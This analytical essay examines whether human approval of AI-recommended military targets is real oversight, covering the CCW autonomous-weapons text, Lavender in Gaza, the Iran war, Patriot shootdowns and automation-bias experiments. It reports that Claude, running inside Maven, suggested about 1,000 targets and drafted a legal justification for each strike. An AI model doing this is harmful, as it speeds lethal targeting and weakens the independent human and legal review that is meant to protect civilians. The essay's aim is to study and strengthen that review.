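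The draft had long included a ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States said another paragraph already covered the point. Austria replied that no delegation had previously objected and that the clause fully reflected existing law. If Austria is right about the law, the duty survives the clause's removal, but an officer or military lawyer who wants to refuse a weapon on this ground can no longer cite the clause.

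### Which human-approved systems does the text cover?

The adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the passage in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Before the report was adopted, the Chair put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole passage and that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered and rejected proposals that would have made them matter.

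Neither Sari nor the Chair discusses nominal approval, so the conclusions about the three cases below are inferences from what they say.

Suppose a missile battery has an automatic mode, but its crew runs it in a mode that waits for an operator to confirm each shot. The battery can still attack without the operator, so the text covers it in both modes. Adding an "approve" button to an otherwise autonomous weapon would not exempt it. The case is harder if the manufacturer has locked the automatic mode but a software update would unlock it. The Chair's explanation does not settle whether a capability counts if someone first has to restore it.

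The text sets a general requirement of control and human judgement for the weapons it covers, but it does not set a minimum time for review or list what the operator must see. If an operator using a covered weapon confirmed every shot without looking, it would be hard to show from the text alone that the approval was inadequate.

**Software that only recommends targets for a weapon that a human fires** falls outside the characterisation, because nothing in the arrangement can attack until people act. If the software picks a building, an officer accepts it and a pilot bombs it, the officer's acceptance counts as human intervention however little thought went into it, because the test concerns what the system could do without the officer. Someone who accepts everything arguably does not really intervene. That argument has moral force, but it fits badly with a test of capability, since the system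 still cannot attack until people act. IHL continues to apply to the attack.

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari's working paper on target selection (2026) quotes a version of that wording. Sari's EJIL: Talk! article gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the earlier wording the station was not part of the weapon system. The Chair said that the new wording, "operating together", means the same thing in less contentious words, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may check it and any of several weapons may strike it, in combinations that may change from one attack to the next. Under a literal reading of the new wording, a component could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because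 it can contribute to an attack. It might then need the legal review required for new weapons.

The same recommendation software could therefore be outside the text at first and inside it once engineers connect it to a weapon that can act on its output. If an officer has to read the coordinates and type them into the weapon, the combination cannot attack without a human. If the data flow automatically and the officer only clicks to release them, whether the text covers the combination depends on whether the network could run with the click requirement switched off. The officer may give the target the same amount of thought in both arrangements.

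The Chair also explained a clause on target selection, distinguishing two cases. In the first, the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. In the second, they set a category and the system chooses targets within it. Only the second clearly leaves the system within the characterisation. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, and it leaves the same doubt about a formation that software proposes and an officer merely accepts. The Chair's word "themselves" gives some support to the stricter reading that accepting a proposal is not enough, but the Chair did not say how much a person must do.

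### What governments think they agreed to

Türkiye joined the consensus but stated that "control" and "human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It added that the text does not require constant direct control and must not become a step towards a binding treaty. Russia took a similar view at a preparatory meeting later in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control, which would allow a government to count a ten-second approval as control.

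The United States objected that several paragraphs misstated the law or went beyond the group's mandate. It was willing to list three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. But it said that how much people can assess depends on the time they have. That is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but less reassuring when commanders have chosen the pace themselves, because a time shortage they created would lower the standard. By 3 September the American delegation thought the overall approach was balanced and was eager to finish.

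Austria accepted the report but was evidently disappointed. It told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that another round of discussion would solve nothing. It wanted the November conference to open negotiations on a protocol to the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states supported negotiating on the basis of the draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70, including 66 CCW parties, which is about half the convention's membership. However, a single objection can block a decision in the CCW.

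### The November conference and the General Assembly

Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, previewed the Review Conference, which was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The outcome came on 21 November. The parties allowed two more years to elaborate an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but falls short of the protocol negotiations that Austria had requested. Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, counts the outcome as a failure to agree binding rules after 13 years of talks. The next two years could still produce a protocol, or a political declaration that repeats the September text. The deleted clauses can return only if the states that opposed them give way.

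No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on these weapons do not bind governments. Austria and 20 other states introduced the Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and 156 states voted for it. It called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The vote showed wide support for treaty talks, though not for any particular standard of human control.

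Decision-support systems fit better in a separate UN discussion of military AI. General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on AI in the military domain, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Software that recommends targets falls within that focus. The resolution did not open negotiations on rules for such software.

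## Do people who approve AI-recommended targets really decide?

If software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects those 10. A careless reviewer who rejects 10 at random will, on average, reject one wrong target and nine right ones, and approve the other nine wrong targets. Both reviewers approve 90% of the list, so no one could tell them apart by approval rate alone.

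The perfect reviewer and the careless one differ in the share of errors they catch, which is 100% for the first and 10% for the second. Someone who rejects targets at random rejects right and wrong ones at the same rate, so a reviewer helps only by rejecting wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. Measuring this requires knowing which targets were wrong, and in a war people often find that out late or never. The evidence from real wars is therefore mostly about how much time and information reviewers had, while the figures on errors come from experiments.

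### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known case is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to look for suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software learned the characteristics of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People with a high enough score became potential targets, about 37,000 of them at the peak.

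Abraham reports that intelligence staff checked several hundred of the results by hand and found about 90% of them correct. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. One officer spent around 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man, since the groups' military wings have no women. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same testimonies, quotes an officer who said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

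Checking the target's sex caught errors where the software had marked a woman, but not those where it had marked the wrong man. According to one officer in the fuller text held by the AI Incident Database, most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer could therefore check every target's sex correctly and still miss most of the errors.

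The same officer reviewed dozens of targets a day, which at 20 seconds each would take well under an hour. Officers had other work, but given how little time this took, the short reviews seem to have been at least partly a choice. Another officer defended the choice, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army accepted the margin of error.

The 90% figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. On days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. The error rate was probably higher on those days.

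The officers also described a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks. Proportionality requires weighing the expected civilian deaths against the value of the particular target. If the officers' account is right, nobody did this, and a reviewer who spent an hour confirming the target's identity would still not have made that judgement.

The Israeli military denies most of this. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it uses no AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and each strike needs its own assessment of civilian harm. In an earlier statement, quoted in the AI Incident Database, it acknowledged using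 automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

The two sides contradict each other on what Lavender does. They conflict less on human review, because the military mostly cites its rules while the officers describe their practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and identifies what happens after the software's initial analysis as the main issue. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. The officers also disagree on dates. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said that the general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war.

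Later work supports parts of the officers' account. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis of Lavender, concludes that the system violates IHL. The NZ Herald describes a fuller procedure for some software, in which an analyst vets a recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. The depth of review may have varied a good deal between tools and periods.

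The most recent testimony suggests that human approval can fail even when the officer has the relevant information. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* introduces a September 2026 documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One officer said they knew of hundreds of cases in which families were at home, and cleared the bombing anyway. The military replied that trained people make its targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. If the officer's account is accurate, a trained person did decide in these cases, but that is not reassuring. The officer already knew families were at home, so a better screen would not have changed the decision.

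Pressure from political leaders may explain the number of strikes more than the software does. Two days into the war, Israel's prime minister asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000, according to an Israeli newspaper account cited in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

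### American targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces used AI tools to sift data. He said that humans always make the final decision on targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Maven Smart System, a data and planning program built by Palantir, identified priority targets and helped choose weapons.

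The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, Claude ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The same article reports that the software produced hundreds of coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The drafted justifications are especially worrying for legal review, because a lawyer who is given a finished argument for a strike has to work out the case against it alone.

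A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, since many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets months earlier. Officials have not said how long reviewers took, what they saw or how many recommendations they rejected, so Cooper's assurance cannot be tested.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 165 to 175, most of them schoolchildren. A preliminary American investigation found US forces responsible. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base, and the targeting coordinates apparently came from intelligence that did not show the school.

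Many commentators suspected that AI played a role in the deadly US strike on a school in Iran, though GZERO Media points out that they had no evidence of this. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI was involved. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread partly because computer systems were not connected. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had released no findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

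Minab is therefore poor evidence of automation bias, but better evidence that an approval can be nominal without any AI. A reviewer could have studied the old file for an hour and still approved the strike.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The problem is older than machine learning. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an incoming anti-radar missile, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A US Defense Science Board report later found that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

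The Patriot air defence system can engage targets by itself under supervision, so it should be grouped with autonomous weapons rather than target-list software. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied such systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They concluded that decades of automation had left air defence operators with a small but very demanding role. Operators often don't understand how the system classifies targets, know too little about the surrounding situation to question its classifications, and have little time to deliberate. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites their observation that some operators feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

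Patriot operators have little time to decide because an incoming missile can arrive within seconds. A strike on a house in Gaza was less urgent because the house could not move, although the person inside might leave.

### What the experiments found

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned whether their answers were right.

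| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, more varied |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

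In the online experiment, people's initial identifications were correct about two-thirds of the time, but after the robot disagreed, they were correct less than half the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements even when the robot was a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, the version closest to a targeting screen. Those who changed their identifications had been less confident beforehand (about 50%) than those who didn't (about 66%).

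Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, because the participants had only a fading memory to go on, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If they had been right, following it would have made sense. Their mistake was to credit it with an ability they had never seen it demonstrate, even though it had told them it could be wrong.

In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.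 A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse reviewers if it teaches them just enough to replace their distrust of AI with overreliance.

In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to name the terrorist among several people. Almost nobody picked person C unaided, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had picked C. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away. A reviewer who has experience working with an AI may therefore be a less independent check on it than a new reviewer.

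Studies of civilians cannot show how trained officers behave when they have real intelligence, a commander waiting and legal liability. Officers might be more sceptical than students because of their training, or less sceptical because they are used to relying on equipment. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests on people with military or police experience. Their robot also disagreed with participants half the time. People reviewing software that is usually right have fewer errors to catch, and may well become more complacent as a result.

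### The case for the software

Human targeting was never reliable. American drone strikes killed hundreds of civilians by official counts and perhaps a few thousand by independent ones, and Holbrook and colleagues attribute many of these deaths partly to human bias. An officer Abraham interviewed trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, but the officer was defending a system that had a known error rate and that the army had chosen not to check.

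Suppose software is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone from the same data is right 72% of the time, like the students in the laboratory. When they disagree, the software is more likely to be right, so a reviewer who overrules it will usually make the target list worse. The reviewer can improve the list only by knowing something the software doesn't, such as who is carrying the phone this week. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore helps little unless they also get better evidence.

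Software can supply some of that evidence. The NZ Herald describes Israeli image recognition that detects tiny changes across years of satellite footage and cuts a week's work to 30 minutes. A similar comparison at Minab might have flagged the new walls and the separate entrance. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* describes AI being used to assess and reduce civilian harm. The time such tools save could be used to check each target more thoroughly, but the officers say that in Gaza it was used to attack more targets.

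### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it. Someone who has to approve targets in 20 seconds could easily be blamed in this way.

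An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said that AI may have played a part in the Minab strike, but that it was ultimately a human error if nobody had updated the intelligence. That is fair, but it leaves open whose error it was. If the file was old, the person who approved the strike from it had much less control over the outcome than whoever was responsible for keeping it current.

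Elish's idea can also be used to excuse people who are responsible for their decisions. One of Abraham's sources, an officer, added about 1,200 names to a system that tracked people to their homes. The officer did this on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and said, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made." The term "crumple zone" doesn't describe this officer or the one who cleared strikes on homes while knowing that families were inside.

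### Safeguards for real review

**A minimum review time** is the easiest safeguard to write into a rule, and it would prohibit the 20-second check, but there is only weak evidence that it would work alone. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to examine. A fixed minimum would also be unworkable for a ship under missile attack.

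Giving reviewers **independent evidence** has better support. According to the available accounts, reviewers in both the Lavender and Minab cases lacked the one fact that would have changed their minds. In previous wars, Israeli officers cross-checked the evidence for targeting each person, and a legal adviser signed off. A reviewer could also form a view before seeing the software's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which measures that push people to think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI, but that study was about planning healthy meals. Participants in their own study did commit to an answer first, and this did not protect them from overreliance. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, recommends making the AI's reasoning visible. But an explanation from the same software is not independent evidence, and a persuasive one might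 increase the bias.

**Planted errors** would measure how often a reviewer catches wrong targets, which the approval rate cannot do. Supervisors would add targets they know to be wrong to the list, firmly block any strike against them, and count how many the reviewer rejects. Airports do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Twenty planted errors would be enough to identify the careless reviewer from the invented example, who would catch about two on average and would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching ten or more. The result depends on which errors are planted, though. If they were all women, the officers who checked only that a target was a man would score 100%. The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the software really makes, such as missing that a phone has changed hands.

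Logs of what the reviewer saw, for how long, and what they did next would let investigators settle disputes like the one over Lavender, where the officers and the military give conflicting accounts. The logs would not stop a bad strike. Someone outside the unit has to read them, and they have to include the evidence on the screen, because a record of approvals alone would make both reviewers in the invented example look the same.

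The evidence here on whether officers have **a real power to refuse** comes from testimony and not experiments, but the testimony is strong. Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, while commanders shouted at them for more targets. One said that calling off an attack made little difference because the officer moved on to the next of 36,000 names. Armed forces could track whether rejected targets return to the list without new evidence, and whether officers who reject many targets lose their posts.
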